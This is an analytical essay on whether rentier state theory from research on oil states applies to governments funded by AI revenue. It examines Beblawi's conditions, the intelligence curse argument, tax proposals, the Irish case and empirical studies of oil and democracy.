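# Objections to applying rentier state theory to AI-funded states

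## Rentier state theory and its extension to AI

Rentier state theory, developed in political science, holds that governments funded by income from a resource such as oil, rather than by taxes, are less accountable to their citizens because they do not depend on them for revenue. Scholars of the Middle East developed the theory from the 1970s onward, largely to explain why the Gulf oil monarchies had grown rich without becoming democratic. It is now part of the basis for a wider literature on the political resource curse, the claim that resource wealth harms democracy and accountability.

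Some writers have since applied the theory to artificial intelligence. If AI systems came to do most of the work in an economy, a government could draw most of its revenue from those systems or from the companies that own them. On this view, its citizens would then be in much the same position as the citizens of an oil state. No such AI-funded state exists, so this expectation rests on an analogy, which holds only to the extent that AI fits the details of the theory about oil.

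### Rent and the rentier state

Rent, in the economist's sense, is income above what it takes to keep an asset in use. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $15 to extract, including a normal return to investors. The other $55 is rent. Older economists thought of rent as a reward for owning a natural resource, and Levins (2013), in *The Rentier State and the Survival of Arab Absolute Monarchies*, repeats their definition of it as the surplus that goes to the landowner after all costs of production. Malik (2017) argues for a broader notion that also includes foreign aid, migrants' remittances and the gains that governments create by manipulating the economy. Applying the idea to AI requires some such broadening, since language models are not natural resources.

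The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. He defined rentier states as "those countries that receive on a regular basis substantial amounts of external rent" (quoted in Pobedonostsev, *The pitfalls of rent-seeking*). Rent is external when foreign people, companies or governments pay it. Oil is the usual source, but Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, also counts the fees that Egypt collects from ships in the Suez Canal.

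Hazem Beblawi, an economist who later became prime minister of Egypt, tightened the definition. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, set four conditions:

1. Rent predominates in the economy. Every economy contains some rent, so this is a matter of degree and of judgement.
2. The rent comes from abroad.
3. Only a few people generate it, while the majority distribute it or spend it.
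4. The government is its principal recipient.

Beblawi called the foreign origin of the rent crucial. He argued that domestic rent cannot last without a vigorous productive sector, because somebody in the country has to create the wealth that the landlord shares in. Such a country may have a powerful rentier class, but it also has a productive class, whereas rent from abroad can support an economy with hardly any productive class. The condition that only a few people generate the rent excludes countries that live on tourism, where foreigners pay to use natural endowments such as beaches but most of the population works for the money. Beblawi expected that if only a few people controlled the income, they would seize political power or the political elite would take the income from them. He therefore treated the government's role as a corollary.

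The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted the description closely. Oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of their exports, but employed no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the labour force. The conditions are still used, sometimes in shortened form. The Belfer Center (2026) gives three: an external source, little work, and a government that takes most of the income. Even with oil, however, governments do not automatically capture most of the income. By Pobedonostsev's figures, the Russian state from the mid-2000s turned roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the country's resource rent into budget revenue, while the Venezuelan state turned only 10 to 15 per cent, although both had powerful national oil companies.

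Beblawi's co-editor Giacomo Luciani argued that a state that taxes its economy gains when the economy grows, while a state that merely allocates income from abroad does not. For the second kind of state, he concluded, "all it needs is an expenditure policy" (quoted in Gray, *Towards a Theory of ‘Late Rentierism’ in the Arab States*). The AI version of the theory largely applies this argument about oil states to a new source of income.

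### From rent to weak accountability

Low taxation is the oldest explanation for why a government's income affects whether it answers to its people. Beblawi wrote that citizens with almost no taxes to pay are "far less demanding in terms of political participation". This explanation rests on the idea of a fiscal contract, in which rulers who need broad taxes grant representation to the people who pay them.

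Moore (2004), in *Revenues, State Formation, and the Quality of Governance in Developing Countries*, reconstructs the contract from the history of western Europe. A ruler under constant threat of war needs money. He can take it by force, but then people resist and the collectors keep much of the proceeds. Or he can let the taxpayers' representatives agree to the taxes and help decide how the money is spent. Collection then becomes cheaper and more predictable, the representatives watch for waste, and the ruler gains a stake in the taxpayers' prosperity. Moore thinks that mobile capital tipped rulers towards the bargain, because a London merchant whom the king treated badly, unlike a peasant tied to his land, could move his business to Amsterdam. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue more generally that citizens may gain more from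 such bargains when their assets are more mobile.

This has an uncomfortable implication for AI-funded states, which neither paper addresses. The valuable and possibly mobile asset would belong to the AI companies, so a government that had to bargain for revenue would bargain with them. The fiscal contract could work exactly as described and still do nothing for ordinary voters.

Moore is cautious about applying the European story elsewhere. England already had a parliament in which large taxpayers and overseas traders had a voice. It was also mainly a naval power, and since a navy is badly suited to repressing the population at home, merchants could vote the king money without much fear that he would use it against them. Ross cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for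 how they used the money. Heavy taxes had led to revolts in the countryside, but not to pressure for democracy. If Waterbury is right, the absence of taxes cannot be the main reason that pressure was weak.

Governments can also buy consent by spending rent. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began to buy land from notable families at prices that, according to Beblawi, bore hardly any relation to its market value. Other Gulf rulers copied the system, and most citizens could expect a government job. Gulf governments were still using this method during the Arab uprisings of 2011. Levins cites press reports from that spring that Kuwait gave each person a $4,000 handout and 14 months of free food, and that Saudi Arabia raised public-sector pay by 15 per cent. Ross describes how governments can also use the money more subtly, to keep business associations and civic groups dependent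 on the state so that nobody is independent enough to demand political rights. Scholars disagree about whether governments do this deliberately.

The government can also spend the money on force. Ross notes that people in resource-rich states may want democracy as much as people anywhere else, but their rulers may be able to afford to stop them. In the Republic of Congo, the oil boom of the 1990s paid for larger armed forces and a special presidential guard. Rulers have an obvious self-interest in building up their forces, but Ross adds that they may also be responding to regional conflict, which oil or minerals in a minority's territory can provoke. Repression has limits, however. Iran's monarchy spent much of its oil income on the military and still fell in 1979, and Gray argues that every rentier ruler needs some legitimacy and has to respond to some of what society wants, even without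 being democratic.

These explanations are compatible, since a government can use low taxes, handouts and police at the same time. Ross also tested a social explanation, in which growth from oil fails to produce the education and the specialised, independent workforce that create a demand for democracy elsewhere. He found at least limited support for the fiscal, repressive and social explanations, but when he later reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), scholars had still not agreed on which mechanisms link oil to its political effects.

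### The argument about AI

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, draws the analogy in his letter *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*. The ruler of an oil-rich country can hire foreign contractors to extract the oil and use the proceeds to pay security forces. Most people in the country then add little economic value, and the ruler has little reason to help them thrive. Ng worries that AI could put many more people in that position, "particularly in less democratic countries".

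Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop this idea in *The Intelligence Curse* and apply it to democracies as well. They argue that states and companies look after people because people offer a return on investment, usually as taxes or profits, and can affect who holds power, by voting or by threatening revolt. A state that taxes a diverse economy earns more when its citizens are more productive, so it pays for schools, roads and reliable courts. These investments also leave citizens better able to press their demands.

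Suppose that AI can do almost any job better and more cheaply than a person. Companies have no reason to hire, so wages disappear, and income tax goes with them. The state still collects revenue by taxing the companies that make or use AI. But educating citizens no longer adds to that revenue, and money once spent on schools earns more when spent on data centres and power plants. So the state stops investing in people, and people without incomes have little left to bargain with. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. They write that the curse is taking hold when the revenue of rich countries starts to look like that of oil states. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil brings in about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

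A common objection is that people will always want human teachers. Proponents of extending the theory to AI reply that parents may well want them, but the state will have no incentive to fund the schools. A universal basic income faces a similar problem, since the tax to pay for it would fall largely on the AI companies, and a country that imposed it could fall behind its rivals. Proponents also expect the curse to be stronger than oil's. Oil's owners have some reason to build up other industries because oil, unlike AI, runs out. An oil state also needs people to pump the oil and protect its rulers, whereas AI could eventually replace the workers, officials and soldiers.

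Some of Drago and Laine's evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is extremely poor despite having $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but untapped minerals yield no rent. The example also concerns living standards, and Ross had warned that writers on rentier states often confuse the claim that oil harms development with the claim that it harms democracy. Their argument about power also has a gap, because a vote does not lose its force when the treasury finds a new source of income. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolt hopeless, which would protect an autocrat but would not stop voters from removing an elected government. They also accept that strong institutions can make a resource serve the public, as in Norway.

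In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a more general premise. They argue that states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and protest, but perhaps more because states cannot function without people. Their first example is taxes. Most governments rely heavily on their citizens for revenue, so they have to nurture innovation and skilled work. If AI systems come to do much of that work, they will also generate much of the tax revenue, and the state will rely less on its people's abilities and more on AI and its profits. Society might then begin to lose "one of the major drivers of civic participation and democracy". They cite rentier states as an existing case.

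That passage is short and carefully conditional. Much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns other ways the state depends on people. Police and soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that mistreats the population it recruits them from risks being overthrown. Officials apply the law with some discretion. An oil monarch has to keep police, soldiers and officials content however full the treasury is, whereas a government with automated security forces and an automated civil service would not. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that as citizens contribute less, the state has less to lose by rolling back their liberties.

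### Three claims in one analogy

The comparison with oil states thus combines three claims, some of which could be true and others false. The revenue claim is that an AI-funded state would get its money from a narrow source other than its people's work. The dependence claim is that its rulers would then no longer need the people as taxpayers, workers or supporters. The treatment claim is that such rulers would neglect their citizens or take away their political rights.

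Oil revenue does not determine how well a state treats its citizens. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had slightly more than $8,000 a head in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog trace such differences to how seriously rulers take the threat of revolt, so the two countries' rulers differed in their dependence on popular acquiescence, not in their source of income. Rulers can also treat people well without being accountable to them. Omanis got clinics but no say in government, and people receiving a generous basic income from an AI-funded state could be in the same position.

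One objection to the revenue claim is that AI income would be domestic and taxable. If the companies are at home and the government has to tax them, the money may not be rent in Beblawi's sense. Research in which the effects of oil vary with a country's institutions counts against the treatment claim, because it suggests that similar revenue can lead to quite different outcomes for citizens. Others dispute the dependence claim by arguing that established democracies differ from post-colonial oil states, since a government that can lose an election needs its voters wherever its money comes from.

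## Would AI income be domestic and taxable?

The objection to the revenue claim starts from Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, by which an AI company in California looks more like an ordinary business than an oil field. Gulf rulers in the 1980s received money from foreigners for oil that their governments controlled. The AI company belongs to private shareholders, sells to both American and foreign customers, and pays the government whatever tax law requires.

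This objection is an inference from writing about oil, which was Beblawi's subject when he set out his conditions in 1987. Drago and Laine also expect AI income to reach the state as tax on companies, but they deny that this would protect citizens.

### Beblawi's conditions applied to AI

Whether rent would predominate in the economy depends on how far above their costs AI companies can charge. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) assumes that the owners of AI collect rent worth about an eighth of national output, and also considers cases of a quarter and nearly half. Only the last case comes near the 60 to 80 per cent of GDP that oil contributed in the Arab oil states Beblawi described.

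The requirement that rent come from abroad separates countries that host AI companies from countries that import AI. In a host such as the United States, payments by domestic customers do not meet this requirement. Beblawi called internal rent "a situation of domestic payment transfer in a productive economy". But when a German manufacturer pays an American AI company more than the service costs to provide, the United States receives external rent. A small host that exported most of its AI services could resemble Kuwait more closely than the United States does. An importer such as Britain pays the rent, so its position is closer to that of the countries that bought the oil.

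Beblawi required rent to be external because domestic rent needs a productive sector behind it. In 1987 that sector meant a class of people with their own interests, who could stand up to the landlord. If AI systems did the producing, all of the rent could be domestic without such a class. AI income would then fail Beblawi's test, but the reason for the test would no longer apply.

Rentier state theory requires that only a few people generate the rent, and AI does not yet fit this condition well. Much of AI's value now comes from employees using it in their own jobs, so it resembles tourism, which Beblawi excluded, more than it resembles oil. If AI replaced those employees, as in Drago and Laine's scenario, both countries that host AI and countries that import it would meet the condition. An importing country could then have few people in production and no rent to share among the rest.

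Today's AI industry differs most from oil on Beblawi's last condition, that the government is the main recipient. AI income belongs to shareholders unless a legislature decides otherwise. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists several American proposals, including Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time tax payable in company shares and Senator Mark Kelly's fund, which technology firms would finance. Legislatures have passed more modest measures. Virginia's lawmakers, for example, approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

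Existing taxes reach some of the money from AI. Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, argue that ordinary taxes on profits, capital gains and property are enough without a special tax on AI. Both work at the Tax Foundation, an American think tank that favours broad taxes at low rates. They point to Loudoun County in Virginia, which lowered the tax burden on residents in 2025 partly because data centres were paying so much property tax. They present this as good news, and it presumably is for the residents. It is also a very small example of what rentier state theory describes, in which a government needs less money from its people because it has another source of revenue.

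Beblawi expected the few who control the rent to take political power unless the political elite took the rent first. But if AI companies kept the rent, a country could have a powerful rentier class without a rentier state. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine similarly expect AI developers to become "the new rentiers", drawing income from every business that uses AI to replace its workers.

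### Competition among AI companies

AI may not generate much rent for a state to take. In the online discussion of the first version of Drago's essay, one reader objected that oil is already in the ground and keeps roughly the same value whatever its owner does, whereas an AI model loses value when a competitor releases a stronger or cheaper one. On this view, the developer has to spend everything on the next model and cannot live off the last. The reader added that this holds only as long as no company gets far enough ahead to shut out competition for good.

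The companies' finances fit this description so far. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue had almost tripled from a year earlier, but that the company had still made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). Fortune reported spending plans of roughly $740 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in 2026 alone (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, October 2026). Bunn and Muresiano note that AI companies' high share prices do not yet reflect taxable profits. A treasury that depended on those companies' profits today could be in serious trouble.

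However, the rent could still arrive after the losses of the building boom. Investors are paying for the data centres because they expect profits later. Rent can also collect at other points in the supply chain. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, point to Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips, the small number of companies that develop the leading models, and the few firms that own the operating systems and office software through which AI reaches its users. In their model, a supplier with market power charges businesses one fee for access and another for use. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier recovers the rent through the other. Drago and Laine also expect land, energy and data centres to hold their value after labour has lost its value. Fierce competition between developers might therefore shift the rent to the owners of chips and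 sites.

Drago answered this in a reply to another reader, who had questioned whether advanced AI need resemble a resource. He wrote that he meant AI creates incentives like those of the resource curse, "not that it would literally behave like a resource". This defence is stronger than it may look, because the argument about incentives requires income that does not come from people's work, but it does not require rent in the economist's sense. Suppose competition pushed the price of AI down to its cost. There would be no rent, customers would pay less, and the state would tax the ordinary return on machines. If the machines did nearly all the work, educating citizens would still add almost nothing to revenue.

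Oil is convenient for a ruler partly because it cannot leave, whereas companies can build their next data centre in another country. A government that lives on a competitive industry therefore has to keep offering reliable power, courts and security. This puts it under real pressure to perform, though the pressure comes from companies rather than citizens. The reader who raised the competition objection thought competition could be worse for ordinary people, because a contented rentier might at least leave them their land, while companies in an endless race would want that too.

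### A state that lives on company tax

Drago and Laine's test for the onset of the curse is whether rich countries' revenue comes to look like that of resource states. Besides giving the shares for Norway and Saudi Arabia, they say the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its state revenue from mining.

The comparison is rough. The 75 per cent figure for Saudi Arabia is high for recent years. The finance ministry reported 755 billion riyals of oil revenue out of 1,212 billion in 2023, or about 62 per cent. The OECD average of 11.5 per cent is a share of tax revenue, while the oil shares are of all state revenue, which includes dividends from national oil companies. More seriously, the comparison sets tax from every sort of company, including supermarkets and banks, against income from a single resource. A country that collects 30 per cent of its revenue from a hundred thousand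 varied firms need not resemble an oil state. Norway's oil share, at about 30 per cent, is also almost the same as the Congo's, though the two countries treat their citizens very differently.

The number of firms that pay tax, and what they need from the population, probably matter more than total revenue. Suppose a government collects 100 units a year, 75 of them from workers' wages and spending. It gains revenue when better schools raise people's earnings. AI then replaces most of the workers. The government still collects 100 units, but 70 now come from tax on company profits, and ten firms pay 63 of those. If each pays the same, losing one costs the government 6.3 units, so any of them can get the finance minister's attention. All of the government's revenue is still domestic and approved by the legislature, but it now has little financial reason to care whether its citizens are educated.

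Now suppose that the citizens own the ten firms in equal shares. The firms pay out their profits, and the citizens pay the 63 units as tax on their dividends. Production is unchanged, but people have an income that does not come from the state, which restores some of their leverage. They can use the income to support newspapers, lawyers and opposition parties, and they can vote out a company's directors. They also notice when the tax goes up, so the fiscal contract can apply to them. But the treasury still lacks its old reason to educate them, because dividends do not depend on the shareholders' skills.

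Ireland is the nearest real case. According to official figures, corporation tax raised €23.8 billion in 2023, or 27 per cent of the state's €88.1 billion in tax revenue. The Revenue Commissioners, Ireland's tax authority, reported that ten companies paid 52 per cent of that corporation tax, so they supplied about 14 per cent of all tax revenue through this one tax. Drago and Laine's test would place Ireland close to Norway, but Ireland remains a working democracy with good public services.

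Dependence on the companies has still affected what Irish governments do. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government joined Apple in fighting the order, and they lost in 2024. Ministers said they were defending the country's tax system and its reputation with investors, and many voters had reason to agree, since multinationals employ many people in Ireland. Income tax and value-added tax still supplied about three-fifths of tax revenue in 2023. The interests of the companies, the treasury and the workforce therefore overlapped considerably. Ireland shows that company tax alone does not produce the curse. But ten AI companies with hardly any employees would pay the tax without creating that overlap, so Ireland is not a test of the case that Drago and Laine fear.

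### How much could a government collect?

The invented government has so far replaced its lost income tax without difficulty, but real governments might not. Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warns in *Will AI pay off the West's debts?* against assuming that tax revenue will grow in step with an AI-driven economy. He argues that capital is harder to tax than labour because its ownership is more concentrated and politically powerful, and because it can move freely across borders. In a later column, *Will AI solve wealthy countries' debt woes?*, he considers it more likely that AI will worsen deficits before it improves them. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) conclude in *The future of tax policy* that the main burden of taxation will have to move away from labour, a change that legislatures will have to make.

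The most detailed estimate for Europe comes from Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. Their model divides the economy into a market sector and tax-funded services such as health care and education. Each sector's output requires many tasks. Machines can do some of them, and progress in AI lengthens the list. The government taxes wages more heavily than profits, as most European governments do. When income shifts from wages to profits at unchanged tax rates, revenue as a share of the economy changes by

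(tax rate on labour − tax rate on capital) × (fall in labour's share of income)

With hypothetical tax rates of 40 per cent on labour income and 20 per cent on capital income, a shift of five per cent of national income from labour to capital would cost the government revenue equal to one per cent of national income.

Bastani and colleagues calibrated the model to the 27 EU countries with data from 2023. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, and each automated task at first costs 20 per cent less. Output grows by 12 per cent. If public services expand as much as households want, the deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of the economy, almost entirely because income moves to profits. The increase varies between countries, mainly with the gap between the two tax rates. It is over three times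 as large in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. If the government instead holds the quantity of public services fixed, the deficit falls by 1.5 points.

The model thus leaves much to political choice. Public services could grow by 7.3 per cent without adding to fiscal pressure, compared with the 11.3 per cent that households would want. Bastani and colleagues also find that a government could offset the pressure by tying cash benefits to prices or wages, since both grow more slowly than the economy. Citizens would then be better off than before but have a smaller share of what the country produced. However, the scenario is much milder than Drago and Laine's, because everyone still has a job and wages rise. The model implies that current European tax systems would capture too little of the new income to pay for everything people want, but it offers little evidence about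 what happens once wages are gone.

Foreign ownership makes the problem worse. In Bastani and colleagues' model, if foreign investors supply the extra machines, the deficit rises even with public services held fixed, because income paid abroad escapes the consumption tax and may escape the capital tax.

Wossnig built his model around this difference between hosts and importers. It simulates many households along with firms, a government and the rest of the world, and records every payment by one party as a receipt by another. It separates the ordinary return on robots from the rent on AI, which an importing country pays abroad as a licence fee. Taxes on company profits, robots, computing power or tokens (the small units of text that language models process) largely miss that fee. A levy on the AI company's revenue within the country, or on the payment as it crosses the border, does reach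 it. In the model, foreigners eventually own about 70 per cent of the importer's capital stock, and almost all of it if the rent grows with automation. In a host country the rent stays at home but few people own it, and taxes on wealth reduce inequality far more than income taxes do.

Wossnig's results depend on the size of the rent he assumed, so they cannot settle whether competition will remove it. They do show that a country that imports AI could lose its income tax revenue without gaining a comparable source, in which case it would not be a rentier state. Some countries that host AI companies might be in a similar position. Athey and Scott Morton, who also model AI as an import, suggest that treating AI as an import may approximate a country whose own AI companies do not spread their profits through the domestic economy.

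### On whom the state would depend

Rentier state theory only partly describes a government that cannot tax its AI companies. An oil monarch can pay for handouts and police without asking anybody, but this government is neither rich nor independent, and has to cut services, borrow, or offer the companies favours. Yet its weakness gives citizens nothing to bargain with. In the European history behind the fiscal contract, a king's shortage of money helped merchants because they had money to offer. People without wages have none, so a government short of money will court the companies instead. Even if the critics are right that AI income is hard to collect, they may be wrong to find that reassuring.

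A government can choose a tax partly for whom it would make the government depend on. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a percentage surcharge on what a customer pays to use a model. They cite rentier states as a warning and want legislatures to act before governments lose the incentive to do so. The surcharge would fall on final consumers and exempt purchases by businesses, so the state would depend on households having money to spend on AI. That would give it a reason to keep households solvent, though a weaker one if they are spending benefits the state has paid them. The state would also depend on cloud computing companies to count the tokens and report the tax due.

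A tax paid in company shares ties the state to the companies' success. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, defends the bill Sanders introduced in June 2026, which follows their proposal. The bill would give a public fund half of the largest AI companies, a stake worth an estimated $7 trillion, and seats on their boards. The fund could raise money from dividends and by selling some of its shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see the arrangement as democratic control over the companies, and the board seats would let the public block some harmful decisions. But the bill would also bring the United States closer to Beblawi's fourth condition than any ordinary tax would, because the government would own much of the source of the income and would gain whenever the companies cut their customers' wage bills. The fund would have to make payments to the public, so citizens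 would depend on a fund that itself depends on the companies.

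## What research on oil states shows about institutions

Many economists and political scientists think that oil's effect on a country depends on the institutions the country already has. If they are right, the analogy with oil states is a warning for countries with weak courts and unchecked rulers, but it predicts little about countries with strong institutions. This research covered oil and minerals, so applying it to AI is an inference. Drago and Laine concede part of this objection. They name good institutions as one of the two main ways to escape the resource curse, but think few countries have institutions as good as Norway's.

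### Institutions and economic growth

The best-known institutions-conditional finding is about growth. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, begin with a model in which entrepreneurs either run businesses or specialise in grabbing a share of the resource rent, for instance through corruption. Institutions set the ratio between the rent that a producer receives and the rent that a grabber receives. At a ratio of 0, grabbers take everything. At 1, both get the same, so nobody gains by giving up production. Everyone stays in production as long as the ratio is at least

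resource rent ÷ (resource rent + profits if everyone produces)

If the rent is 20 and those profits are 80, a ratio of 0.2 is enough, but if the rent is 80 and the profits are 20, the ratio has to be 0.8. A country with a richer resource therefore needs better institutions. Below the threshold, extra rent makes the country poorer, because each entrepreneur who leaves production also reduces demand for what the others sell. If this carries over to AI, an economy in which AI rents were much larger than all other profits would need a ratio close to 1, so institutions that were good enough for an oil state might not be good enough for an AI-funded one.

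Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on 87 countries, using growth in GDP per head from 1965 to 1990. They measured resources by the share of primary exports in national income in 1970. Their index of institutional quality runs from 0 to 1 and averages ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risks that a government will seize property or break contracts. They estimated that

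effect of resources on annual growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

For a country that scores 0.5, the effect is −6.64, so an extra ten percentage points of national income in primary exports is associated with annual growth about 0.66 percentage points lower. The two terms cancel out at a score of 0.93 (14.34 ÷ 15.40), where the negative effect disappears. Fifteen of the 87 countries scored higher, including the United States, Canada, Norway and Australia.

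The threshold is less exact than it looks. The same calculation gives about 0.60 when mineral production replaces primary exports, and 0.99 when the African countries are excluded. Without those countries, the interaction between resources and institutions is also no longer statistically significant. The ratings date only from the 1980s, so some countries may have scored well because they had already grown rich.

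A bigger problem for the objection is that Mehlum and colleagues measured growth, not accountability. Their index of institutional quality describes how safe a country is for investors. When they split 42 resource-rich countries in half by this index, the better half included Gabon, Cameroon and Tunisia, all autocracies at the time. An AI-funded state could likewise protect its companies' property and grow quickly while ignoring its people. Brock Smith's *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013) found that after major resource discoveries since 1950, GDP per head and education rose and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions suffered.

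### Oil discoveries and democracy

For evidence on democracy, Drago and Laine themselves cite *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019). Masi and Ricciuti studied what happened in 12 developing countries after the rate of new oil discoveries peaked. They expected rulers to then guard the remaining oil more jealously, unless democratic institutions stopped them.

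Masi and Ricciuti used a technique called synthetic control. For each country, they built a comparison from a weighted mix of countries without such a peak, chosen to match its earlier democracy score and other characteristics. The comparison for the Republic of Congo is about two-thirds Liberia, with some Jordan and Zambia. India's is mostly Japan and Costa Rica. Any later gap between the country and its comparison is the estimated effect of the peak. They then ran the same calculation on countries that had no peak, to see how often a gap of that size appears by chance.

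Cameroon, Chad, the Republic of Congo, Sudan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan ended up significantly less democratic than their comparisons. Brazil fell behind for about ten years and then caught up, while the results for Mexico and Tunisia were mostly inconclusive. Gabon ended up more democratic than its comparison, which Masi and Ricciuti attribute to reforms that followed unrest in 1990. India and Colombia, the only two countries that had been highly democratic beforehand, showed no significant effect.

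The losses in democracy are relative to the comparison countries, so Drago and Laine overstate the finding when they report that most states became less democratic after discovering oil. Cameroon's democracy score rose, but its comparison countries democratised much further. Vietnam's score never changed, and its oil peak came in 1975, the year the communists won the war. Their victory explains one-party rule there far better than oil does.

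The favourable evidence about democracies comes from two countries, India and Colombia, and neither depended on oil. Before their peaks, rents from all natural resources were about 2 per cent of GDP in India and 7 per cent in Colombia, compared with 40 per cent in the Republic of Congo. The two cases therefore show that a democracy can survive finding oil, but not that it can survive depending on oil for its revenue. However, a broader study, Caselli and Tesei's *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (2011), also found that windfalls have no effect on the political system of a democracy.

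### Does oil hinder democracy at all?

Ross's 2001 study brought statistical analysis to the political resource curse. Across 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, it found that the more a country relied on fuel exports, the less democratic it was. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons cannot separate the effect of oil from the other differences between, say, Saudi Arabia and Sweden. They used data going back to 1800 to track how each country changed over time. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that this reliance might have harmed democracy in only eight and seemed to have helped it in 19.

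In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found a curse that began around 1980. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the rent from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries, but after 1980 the other countries became democratic more than twice as often as the oil producers.

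The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to compare. Haber and Menaldo pooled two centuries, for most of which governments had little oil money, and compared oil states with their own past. The rest of the world moved much further toward democracy after the 1970s than oil states did, but oil states also became somewhat more democratic, so comparing them only with their own past can make oil look beneficial. Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, though the effect they found is modest. With the break set at 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years; with the break at 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. They also accept that oil helps autocracies last but has no average effect on democracies, so even defenders of the resource curse give critics of the AI analogy some support.

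In their explanation, it also matters who receives the income. A country whose AI companies keep most of the money is in some ways like an oil producer before nationalisation. If Andersen and Ross are right, the risk to accountability would grow as the government took a larger share.

Menaldo raises a deeper objection in *The Institutions Curse* (2016). A government without the officials to tax incomes and sales still needs money, and a few oil wells are much easier to tax than a million shopkeepers. States may therefore turn to resources because they are weak, in which case researchers have the causation backwards. A common measure of reliance on oil, its share of the economy, adds to the problem. Suppose two countries each earn $1,000 per person from oil, while the rest of the economy produces $9,000 per person in one and $1,000 in the other. Oil makes up 10 per cent of the richer economy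 and 50 per cent of the poorer one, so the poorer country looks more dependent only because the rest of its economy is smaller.

Andersen and Ross avoid that distortion by measuring oil income per head. Masi and Ricciuti cite research showing that badly governed countries attract less exploration, which would bias results in the opposite direction and make oil look less harmful than it is. But if Menaldo is right, the record of oil states provides little evidence about AI in either direction, because Drago and Laine expect income tax to disappear along with wages, however capable the tax office is. A state could therefore become dependent on AI revenue without having been weak first.

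Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that rents can even stabilise democracy where private wealth is very unequal. Rich families may support a coup there because they fear that a poor majority will vote to tax them heavily. They have less to fear if an elected government can pay for schools and clinics out of oil money. Rents also make power more worth seizing, so Dunning expected the stabilising effect to outweigh this only where inequality was high. Venezuela is the usual example. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl likewise argued that oil helped end military rule there and then kept democracy going for decades. But Dunning's argument requires rent that does not already belong to the rich. If wealthy shareholders own the AI companies, taxing AI means taxing them, and they would have as much reason to resist as any landowner.

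Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, review five decades of this research. They accept that most published studies report a political resource curse, but find that the studies often define it differently and do not necessarily reinforce one another. Latin America's oil producers became democratic, while most African producers made some progress towards democracy and then stalled. Smith and Waldner conclude that the curse, if there is one, is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They argue that the small Gulf states bias the data because they are principalities that survived long enough to be included. After correcting for this, they find no evidence of a curse, and they suggest that oil may have helped some newer democracies become established. If they are right, proponents of the AI analogy are generalising from one region's history.

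### Taxes, benefits and protest

In *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, Kubinec and Milner (2022) directly tested whether low taxes and cheap fuel make people less inclined to demand a say in government, which cross-country statistics cannot show. They ran the study in Algeria in 2019, during mass protests that forced President Abdelaziz Bouteflika from office. They recruited 5,968 Algerians through Facebook and asked how much they had spent on petrol, taxis or goods subject to value-added tax. They then told some participants what they would probably have paid in neighbouring Tunisia, which has little oil and was then a democracy. Petrol, for example, would have cost about twice as much. They told other participants that the Algerian government had come to rely more on oil revenue.

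The information improved people's opinion of the government's performance, as rentier state theory predicts. But while richer people became less willing to join the protests, poorer people became more willing. Kubinec and Milner suggest that poorer Algerians thought the benefits went mostly to the rich. They had not planned the comparison between rich and poor when they registered the experiment, so this result needs to be replicated. The experiment also changed only what people knew, not what they received. Still, it suggests that handouts can provoke protest as well as discourage it, and that an AI-funded government trying to buy consent would have to be seen as distributing the money fairly.

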